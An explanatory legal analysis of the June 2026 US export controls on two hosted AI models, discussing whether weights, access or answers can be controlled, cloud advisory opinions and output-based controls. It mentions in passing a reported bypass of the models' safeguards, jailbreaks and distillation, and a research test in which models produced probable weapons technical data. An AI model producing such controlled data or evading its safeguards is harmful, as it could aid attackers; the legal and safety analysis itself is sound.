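# Export controls on the outputs of AI models, and whether query filters make a ban on all foreign access unnecessary

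## What did the US government ban in June 2026, and why did the ban reach everyone?

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, civilian items that also have military uses fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Until 2026, the regulations affected artificial intelligence mainly by limiting sales of advanced chips.

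On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models that Anthropic already had on the market, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. From that evening, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or release it to any foreign person. Within hours, it switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The controls stayed in force for eighteen days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), describes this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model. Officials feared that some of the models' answers could help cyberattackers, but the licence requirement applied equally to answers such as a translated letter or a corrected line of code.

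### Licences, foreign persons and hosted models

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transfer. To find out whether they need one, exporters normally look the item up on a published control list and then check the destination, because the same item may need a licence for one country but not another.

If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, US law treats that as an export to the person's own country, called a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule on the grounds that there is no more effective way to pass on sensitive know-how than to work next to someone in a laboratory. The rule covers tourists, students and diplomats as well as employees. Normally, the company needs a licence only if sending the technology to the person's home country would also require one.

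Press accounts of the June order often got the term "foreign person" wrong. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, wrote that the order extended to Anthropic's "foreign-born employees", and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* said it covered "non-citizen" staff. Both descriptions are too broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition in the EAR excludes US citizens, wherever they were born, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), and certain protected individuals such as refugees and people with asylum. It includes engineers on temporary work visas, foreign governments, international organisations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. "Foreign national", the phrase Anthropic used, means the same thing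 in the EAR.

Most licence requirements come from published rules that bind every exporter. An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS to one company that certain transfers now need a licence. BIS can send one without first consulting the public, even about an item that was not previously controlled. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) describes the best-known precedent. In 2022, BIS sent letters to chip companies about sales to China some weeks before it issued a general rule. A lawyer complained to the publication that such letters treat companies unequally, because a recipient's competitor may not have received one.

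These letters also need less review inside government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He confirmed that the Anthropic letter had gone out without any such review (S&P Global, 2026).

The June letter was also unusual in what it controlled. An AI model of this kind consists of its weights, which are billions of learned numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Instead, they send requests over the internet, either by typing them or through a program that uses an interface called an API, and the company's servers send back the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, where the user gets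 a program's results without seeing its inner workings. Because every request passes through the company's servers, the company can also use a query filter, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including query filters. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work. To prevent misuse, Anthropic relied mostly on filtering outputs for Fable 5 and on restricting access for Mythos 5.

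Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had reported a way past the models' safeguards, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The same official said the lockdown should last until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps a few weeks. By that account, officials meant the ban to be temporary from the start, though Lutnick put no end date in the letter.

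Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter and reported its wording on 16 June. According to the reprint in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "until further notice" the company must apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He added that Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

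The technical words in that sentence close off different routes:

- An export sends the model out of the United States.
- A re-export moves it from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country.
- A deemed export releases it to a foreign person on American soil, and a deemed re-export does the same in a third country.

Together they applied the requirement to every foreign recipient. Read literally, the phrase about destinations would even cover a US citizen who logged in from Paris, if using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

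Commerce had used is-informed letters before, usually about named buyers or particular countries, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The June letter applied equally to a Canadian and a Russian engineer in San Francisco, whom the ordinary deemed-export rule treats very differently. There was little realistic chance of getting a licence, because the regulation that Lutnick cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, directs the Bureau of Industry and Security to review applications "with a presumption of denial". Commerce had formally imposed a licence requirement, but while it lasted it worked as an access ban, a rule that forbids a class of people to use a running model for any purpose.

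Reports differ on how far Lutnick explained the decision. Reuters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, reported that his letter cited a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both can be right, because he could have named a risk in the language of the regulation without giving any facts about it. Anthropic complained that day that it had received no specific details of the national security concern.

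### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic cut off US citizens in the United States, which the order did not require, because it could not tell them apart from foreign persons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, described the worldwide shutdown as the "net effect" of the order. The company later explained more precisely that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

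An internet connection gives a fair hint of where a user is, but not of the user's citizenship or immigration status, which such a check would have had to establish. An email address or a payment card is no better. Two people in the same American office may share a company account when only one of them is a foreign person. When a business builds the model into its own product, Anthropic deals with the business and may know nothing about the people who type the requests. Anthropic also had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It faced penalties for every mistake, and turning the models off for everyone was the only response certain to comply.

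Another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons on short notice. Banks routinely check identity documents, and an AI company with a few months to prepare could presumably do something similar, though every American user would then have to prove their status. The shutdown therefore became global because of the order's speed as well as its breadth, and a slower order with the same scope might have let many Americans keep their access.

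Anthropic could have applied the rule precisely to its own foreign staff, because an employer knows which of its employees hold work visas. But Rozenshtein pointed out that keeping those employees away from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

According to Anthropic, the shutdown affected a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and one of Anthropic's business customers, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). By then Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting Commerce officials for more than a week.

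### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

Those talks led to a second letter on Friday 26 June, two weeks after the first. (Mayer Brown's summary mistakenly says "one week" later, though it gives the dates as 12 and 26 June.) Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported it. Lutnick addressed this letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, and found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. An annex named these partners, more than 100 US institutions including large companies and government agencies. The letter lifted the licence requirement for these organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees.

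The exemption did not apply to Fable 5, and every organisation not listed in the annex remained under the June controls. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The difference in who could use each model helps explain why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards. Officials could review a list of Mythos 5 users and remove any they objected to. Semafor had reported US concern about Mythos partners with links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Fable 5 was open to the general public, so no such list was possible and the government had to rely on the filters.

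The second letter indicates that Commerce took its June licence requirement to cover remote use of the models, as Anthropic had assumed on the first evening. Lutnick's June letter referred to exporting and releasing "the Mythos or Fable models", which could mean the weights alone. But customers who use Mythos 5 over the internet do not get the weights, so they and their foreign employees would have needed no exemption if the June letter had covered nothing else. Lawyers disputed from the start whether the law supports Commerce's reading.

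On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, writing on X that "a license is no longer required" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The withdrawal came with a third letter, again to Brown, and with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them on its own initiative, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lawyers at Spencer Fane noted that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

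Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July with an additional query filter, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the government to block the reported bypass. By then Mythos 5 was running again at the approved US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners in the US and abroad. This coordination was at least formally voluntary, because a licence was no longer required.

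On 15 June, while both models were still off, Rozenshtein had asked whether the government's worry about certain categories of output, such as answers that might enable an adversary's cyberattack, could justify a ban on all foreign access. In Rozenshtein's view, it could do so only as a precaution, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters did not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones well enough. The company and the government disagreed on the factual question of whether the filters did.

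## Is it the weights, the access or the answers that a government can control?

Rozenshtein listed three things that Commerce could have been trying to control when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the weights, the dangerous answers the models can produce, and all use of the running models. A control on weights concerns the few people who could get a copy, while an access ban concerns everyone who might log in. An output-category control restricts only specified kinds of dangerous answers, such as working attack code, whichever company runs the model.

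Export law works best when an identifiable thing passes from one party to another. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) asks what is transferred when a customer sends a prompt to a hosted model: the weights, the computation that produces the answer, or the capability itself. The Commerce Department did not settle that question in June, and the legality of its order depends heavily on the answer.

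### Weights: the cleanest fit and the shortest reach

Weights are a file, so an employee who copies them to a server in another country sends that file across a border, and one who gives a foreign colleague a copy hands over the whole working model. Rozenshtein called the weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review agreed that giving someone access to them is probably a release.

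The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the entry to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), it applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

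Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. That was nearly four months after President Trump returned to office, not immediately, as Rozenshtein wrote. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) pointed out that the formal notice was still to come. It took another eighteen months, and the BIS rule that deleted the entry for model weights took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

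On the day of the June directive, the regulations still contained a control on model weights, though BIS had told its officers to ignore it. Lutnick did not rely on that control, and it would have been of little use to him because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

A weights control does affect the company's own foreign staff, if their work involves handling the file. Rozenshtein warned that in the long run such a control would make it very hard for American AI companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. An insider who stole the weights for a laboratory abroad would also commit an export offence on top of any other crime, although the control would do little to deter a hacker working for a foreign government.

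None of this addresses what officials said they feared in June. A foreign intelligence service that wants one piece of attack code does not need to steal a model if it can open an account and ask for it.

### Does using a hosted model release it?

To stop people from using a model, Commerce had to treat their use as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding export law to "the mere usage" of AI models. Lutnick's letter relied on two definitions of an export, which raise different difficulties: sending or taking the model out of the United States, and releasing it to a foreign person.

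When a foreign engineer in San Francisco uses Fable 5 as an ordinary customer, section 734.13(b) of the EAR counts this as a deemed export only if "technology" or source code is released to the engineer. Commerce would first have to show that the model is "technology" as the EAR defines it. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996, before anything like Fable was sold.

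Commerce would then have to show that using the model reveals that technology. BIS made this harder in 2016, when it revised its definitions. It explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing. A visitor who walks past a controlled machine without learning how it works has therefore received no export. A Fable customer who sends a thousand questions and reads the replies may have a good sense of how the model behaves, but still could not write down any of its weights. Harvard Law Review thought it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release. If it is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

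The rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people can barely read. The EAR's definition of a deemed export excludes object code. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in the United States the object code of a controlled program without this counting as an export to the employee's country. It would be odd if letting the same person use a program on someone else's server were treated more strictly.

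In the Diffusion Rule, BIS seems to have ruled out using this exclusion to exempt the weights from control, although they too are numbers that a machine runs and a person can barely interpret. The rule lists the weights under 4E091, and "E" is the control list's letter for technology, while "D" is its letter for software.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

For users abroad, the question is whether Anthropic sends them the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains that the EAR do not directly address cloud computing. Companies have therefore relied on advisory opinions, which are letters in which BIS applies its rules to facts a company has described.

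In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that providers therefore do not have to ask about their customers' nationality. In 2026, Anthropic turned off two models because it lacked this information.

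BIS did attach limits. A provider that sends customers controlled software or technical instructions for using the service is exporting them. A US person also needs a licence for any service that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries, even if nothing leaves the United States. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service will assist such work. An AI company that knew a customer was using its model to design a nerve agent could not defend itself by arguing that the weights never left the country.

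The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned the cloud provider's own foreign technicians, who might see controlled technology that a customer had stored. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data and so cannot make a deemed export to its technicians. In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the lawyer Clif Burns found this illogical. A person who shows controlled technology to a foreigner makes a deemed export whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule says "deemed". The opinion is also of little use to an AI company with foreign engineers, because those engineers see the company's own technology.

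The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest match to a hosted model. It considers applications that customers use on the seller's server without downloading them. BIS found "no export of software", since users abroad send in their data and get processed data back. It applied this even to foreign governments using certain encryption programs, although letting them download those programs could have required a licence. The same reasoning seems to apply when the application is an AI model.

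Industry has relied widely on these opinions, according to Mayer Brown, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. But they address particular facts, and BIS warned in 2009 that other facts might lead to other obligations. Some of the facts are different for Fable 5. The 2009 customers brought their own data and ran programs that the provider could not see. BIS treated them as the parties with the main interest in the results, so it did not hold the provider responsible if they exported those results. When a customer asks Fable 5 for code, Anthropic's model writes it, and Anthropic's filters can inspect the output.

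In 2014, right after explaining why no software leaves the country, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", but it did not elaborate. A natural reading is that the answers sent back to the user could contain controlled information. The opinions therefore protect access itself well, but they protect the answers much less.

### The distillation argument

The government's best reply is that getting enough of a model's answers can be equivalent to getting the model itself. To distil a model, someone sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities, though it has different weights. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, since it has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' capabilities in this way. On this view, BIS was right in 2016 that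 access does not count as a release if it reveals nothing, but access to a frontier model does reveal something.

Harvard Law Review responds by again drawing a comparison with object code. A determined engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS has never treated giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export. The mere possibility of laborious extraction, it argues, should not count for more with an AI model.

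This comparison does not fully support Anthropic's position, because the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States. Object code that a company sends abroad is an export like any other. For users abroad, the 2014 opinion is a better comparison. A foreign customer of a cloud storefront can also study how a program behaves and build an imitation, and BIS found no export of software in that case.

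Another problem with the distillation argument is that distilling a model takes a massive number of queries, so a person who asks for help with one contract has not received the model in any sense. At most, the argument shows that the model is released to some customers after a very large number of queries. That would be a reason to license or limit heavy use.

If distillation were the real concern, it would also undermine Rozenshtein's link between filters and the ban. A filter for attack code would not stop a distillation campaign made up of harmless questions, such as ones about chemistry homework. A government that feared copying could therefore defend an access ban even if the cyber filters were perfect. But there is little evidence that Commerce acted on this fear. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that the controls were partly a response to a China-linked group's access to Mythos,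 which raised concerns about distillation. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

### The two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick cited one provision of the statute and one of the regulations. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is not confined to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide order better than the second. A frontier model could also plausibly count as an emerging technology. But the provision does not make every use of a technology an export, so Commerce still had to argue that the use released technology, which the previous two decades of BIS guidance make difficult.

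The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to send an is-informed letter about specific transfers of an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought a finding of risk had some factual basis, given public reports of what the models could do in a cyberattack. They found no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

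Commerce could try to close the gap by invoking diversion, in which goods sold to an acceptable buyer end up with an unacceptable one. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Singapore or pose as a student in Toronto. Commerce could argue that if Anthropic cannot tell these people from its real customers, every foreign account carries a risk of diversion.

This is also a prophylactic argument, but it concerns users, whereas Rozenshtein's concerns uses. Commerce would be banning harmless people as well as harmless questions, because the company cannot identify the dangerous users and its filters cannot identify the dangerous questions. An identity check would help only with the first problem. A good filter would help with both, since it would matter little who was asking if nobody could get the dangerous answer. Even so, the regulation refers to specific transfers,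 and it is odd to describe transfers to everyone abroad that way.

The EAR do not apply to software that its owner has widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review thought Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception for Fable 5. The exception would not normally help a company that keeps its software on its own servers. But if letting people use a model counts as releasing it to them, as Commerce's theory holds, then Anthropic had arguably released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, three days before the order. Commerce might reply that customers accept terms of use and receive nothing they can pass on. That is true, but it also suggests that Anthropic was providing a service rather than releasing software. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users, so the exception would not cover it on any theory.

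The Treasury Department's power to impose economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act fits services better, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. In the 2009 opinion, BIS reminded the cloud provider that it might need a Treasury licence for some customers. But Congress has barred the President from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, has argued that Fable's outputs are such materials. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, which allowed Commerce to act in one evening.

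### Congress and the chip rule of November 2026

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted to give Commerce the power that the department later claimed to have. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's deliberate or careless access to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

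The bill would remove most of the difficulty about release. A Canadian in Toronto who queried a server in Virginia would have remote access to whatever ran on it, and so would a Canadian in San Francisco. Commerce would still have to establish that the model is an item under its jurisdiction, but not that any particular answer was dangerous, since the Secretary's finding is about the item. The bill would also require the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk a planned regulation addresses, how it addresses that risk, and how it may affect the economy, though the committees could not veto it.

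The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the vote record on The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. It was still there in August 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page.

Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot determine what a 2018 statute means. The cloud opinions are stronger evidence because the agency that now claims the power explained in them why comparable services fell outside its rules.

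The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to chips in November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Under the new section 744.24, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined power.

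The rule mainly requires a licence for shipping the hardware, and the remote customer matters because of what the exporter knows about how the hardware will be used. BIS could therefore write the rule without deciding that remote use is an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. One clause comes close to licensing the service itself, because data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or else face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these existing arrangements contestable.

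Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes includes nothing on access to AI models. Its only item about models is the deletion of 4E091. An American company that served its model from a data centre abroad might conceivably come under the rule if Chinese-owned customers used enough computing power there. This would depend on the amount of computing, regardless of whether the customers were asking for exploits or recipes.

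### Answers: an easier release, but a different rule

A control on answers avoids the puzzle that an access ban raises, because a company that sends a user text has plainly revealed that text, whatever one thinks about the weights. The law defines technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein suggested that this arguably covers some model outputs, such as answers that help a user develop controlled software for cyberattacks. Whether an answer qualifies would depend on what it contains.

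In his order, Lutnick instead restricted the two models by name. He did not mention any kinds of answer or identify any controlled item that the answers might help someone build. Mayer Brown thought one could read the order narrowly, as a response to the models' offensive capabilities rather than a claim to authority over AI models in general.

Harvard Law Review further objects that the dangerous answers do not exist yet when a foreign person opens an account. The person has at most potential access to them, which BIS explained in 2016 is not a release. This objection seems right. Commerce may be entitled to require a license for an answer that contains controlled technology when Anthropic sends it. But to require one for the account, it has to rely on the prophylactic argument that nobody can reliably stop such answers later.

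An ordinary control on answers would also distinguish between countries. BIS could require a licence to send a certain kind of attack code to China but not to Canada.

### Four users under three kinds of control

The table shows how each control would affect particular people. It assumes that each control is lawful and, for simplicity, that the access ban and the control on answers both apply to all foreign persons, as the June order did.

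| User | Control on weights | Access ban | Control on dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer on a work visa at the lab in San Francisco | Licence needed to handle the weights | Licence needed for any use | Licence needed only for answers of the listed kinds |
| Canadian lawyer in Toronto drafting a contract | No effect | Licence needed | No effect |
| User in China asking for an exploit | No effect | Licence needed | Licence needed |
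| American in Ohio asking for the same exploit | No effect | No effect | No effect under export law |

The engineer is the only one of the four whom all three controls affect. Under a control on weights, the engineer could still use the model like any customer, but could not work on the weights file. A control on answers would interfere less often, though perhaps at a bad moment. An engineer repairing a filter may have to reproduce the bypass and look at the attack code it produces, and that code could be the kind of answer that needs a licence.

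Only the access ban stops the lawyer from using the model for the contract, which is harmless and has no connection to cybersecurity. In June, the lawyer would have needed a licence that BIS was likely to refuse. Commerce can justify that restriction only by pointing to what other people might ask the model.

A control on weights does not stop the user in China from querying the model. An access ban and a control on answers would both forbid sending that user an exploit, but the company needs different information to comply with each. Under an access ban, it must know who is asking, and the user may claim to be in Ohio. Under a control on answers, it can check the request and the model's output, and refuse to send an exploit to anyone.

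That last policy would also block the American, because a query filter normally has no information about citizenship. Export law does not stop an American company from giving an exploit to a US citizen in the United States, although a citizen who then emailed it to a friend in China might be exporting it. The filter would even block a professional security tester in Ohio who wants the exploit to check a client's network. Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to such testers if it accepted them as partners.

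## When does a model's answer count as a controlled export?

US export law has long covered information as well as goods, so Commerce would not need a new theory of exports to restrict dangerous answers. Under an output-category control, Anthropic would need a licence to send a foreign person an answer containing controlled information, but not to send any other answer.

Before replying to a technical question, the company would have to determine whether the information is needed for an item on a control list, whether someone has already published it, who the exporter is, where the recipient is, and what nationality the recipient holds. The company would also want to know whether it is liable if a user tricks the model. Exporters of blueprints have dealt with most of these questions for decades, but they normally know who their customer is and have time to ask a lawyer.

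### Definitions that depend on content

In ECRA (United States Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019), Congress defined technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". The EAR's definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, adds operation, installation, maintenance and repair, and covers information in any form, from a blueprint to a conversation.

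BIS generally controls only the technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the part that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". This is narrower than "necessary", which taken literally would include arithmetic, since nobody can build a radar without it. BIS gives the example of an imaginary product X that is controlled only at speeds of 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer that uses techniques A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, and one that also uses D and E can reach 400. Only D and E count as required, even though nobody could build the faster product without A, B and C.

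Suppose an engineer in Shanghai asks a model how to make X. An answer that explains A, B and C contains no controlled technology. If the engineer then asks why the product won't run faster, and the model explains D, the company has exported controlled technology.

Some entries on the control list have no numerical threshold. For certain military aircraft, BIS treats any technology peculiar to making the aircraft "for military use" as "required", however minor.

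Weapons come under a separate set of rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control "technical data". The definition in *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), covers information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify an item on the US Munitions List. It excludes scientific and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of what a weapon does.

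The ITAR are also stricter than the EAR. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel noted in Lawfare in December 2025 that the EAR have licence exceptions for allied countries, while the ITAR require government authorisation for almost any export of technical data to a foreign person. They were concerned about AI safety testing, where even an informal discussion with a foreign colleague about weaponising anthrax can cause problems.

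None of these definitions depends on who or what produced the information. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, researchers from the Law Reform Institute conclude that existing law clearly can apply to AI outputs. They argue that a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. This seems right, because if the definitions depended on authorship, an engineer could avoid export law by having a model rewrite a blueprint.

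The focus on content can also help an AI company. On a natural reading, a wrong schematic is not "required" for anything, because nobody can build the item from it. But the company and the user may not be able to tell that it is wrong until somebody tries to build the item.

### From the control list to liability

Most answers are not controlled because they contain no information needed for a listed item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, so the translated letter and the Canadian lawyer's contract are not covered. Other answers contain technology for items that BIS has not listed. BIS calls these items "EAR99", and exporters can usually send them without a licence unless the destination is under embargo or there is a problem with the recipient. The State Department normally regulates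 answers about missiles, because the EAR exclude whatever its ITAR exclusively control.

Published information is outside the EAR too. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines technology as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. If Fable 5 repeats textbook material, Anthropic needs no licence to send the answer, even if it is alarming. BIS cannot change this with an is-informed letter, because it has no jurisdiction over the information.

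BIS can, however, amend the regulation. Under one existing clause, computer files that someone can load straight into a machine to make a gun remain subject to the EAR even after their owner posts them online. This narrow control covers one kind of digital content and depends on what a person can do with the file.

Just Security gives several reasons why AI companies cannot rely on the exclusion for published information for every answer. A model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published, or extrapolate beyond them. Sending an answer to one user does not publish it, even if anyone can open an account. The ITAR's exclusion for the "public domain" is also narrower than the EAR's, because the information must have reached the public through specified channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research.

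The point about combining facts is the most open to dispute. If every fact in an answer is on a public website, a company could argue that the answer contains only published information. The definition sets no threshold for how much rearranging turns old facts into new technology.

ECRA, as codified in the United States Code, also bars Commerce from restricting anything that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from sanctions. That protection covers "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech argues that Fable's outputs qualify. But Congress excluded some information that is controlled on national security grounds, so the argument would probably help most with answers that do not match any entry on a control list.

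Under the EAR, the exporter is whoever in the United States has the power to "determine and control" the sending of the item. A user in China cannot be the exporter, because the user is abroad and receives the information. Just Security therefore argues that the best candidate is the company that developed the model, runs it and gives the user access. The company decides which safeguards to use and who gets access, even if its control over any one answer is imperfect.

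Although the user chooses the question, the company's model composes the answer. This makes the company different from a telephone company, which carries its customers' conversations and does not export what they say. The position is less clear when another business stands between the company and the user. If a German firm builds Claude into its own product and passes an answer on to a customer in Brazil, Anthropic has arguably exported the answer to Germany and the German firm has re-exported it.

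The recipient's location and nationality matter too. In an example from Just Security, a Canadian in Canada may be able to receive a piece of information without a licence. Sending the same information to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export that needs one, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden entirely. As in June, an AI company may be unable to tell which of the three is asking.

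According to Just Security, a developer is not automatically absolved when a user gets controlled information through a jailbreak. Civil liability for export violations is strict, which means the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness. If a filter stops 99,999 out of 100,000 forbidden answers, the developer is still liable for the one that gets through, though officials would presumably consider the filter when deciding whether to pursue the case.

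### The Law Reform Institute's test and trilemma

The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models can produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who used to assess for the State Department's export-control office whether particular items fell under the ITAR. The team questioned models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons on the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

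The team asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards, so the result probably understates what a determined adversary could obtain. But nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct, so some may have been useless. The institute presented the test as a proof of concept, not a measurement of how often models do this. It has not said which weapons it asked about, to avoid giving people a roadmap, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

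The test concerned the State Department's list, but Lutnick acted under the Commerce Department's. Based on the test, a model's answers can probably be controlled exports, but that doesn't show that Fable 5 had produced anything on the Commerce list.

The researchers conclude that AI companies face a trilemma:

- A company cannot reliably decide in real time whether an answer needs a licence. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and would also have to know who the recipient is and whether someone has already published the material.
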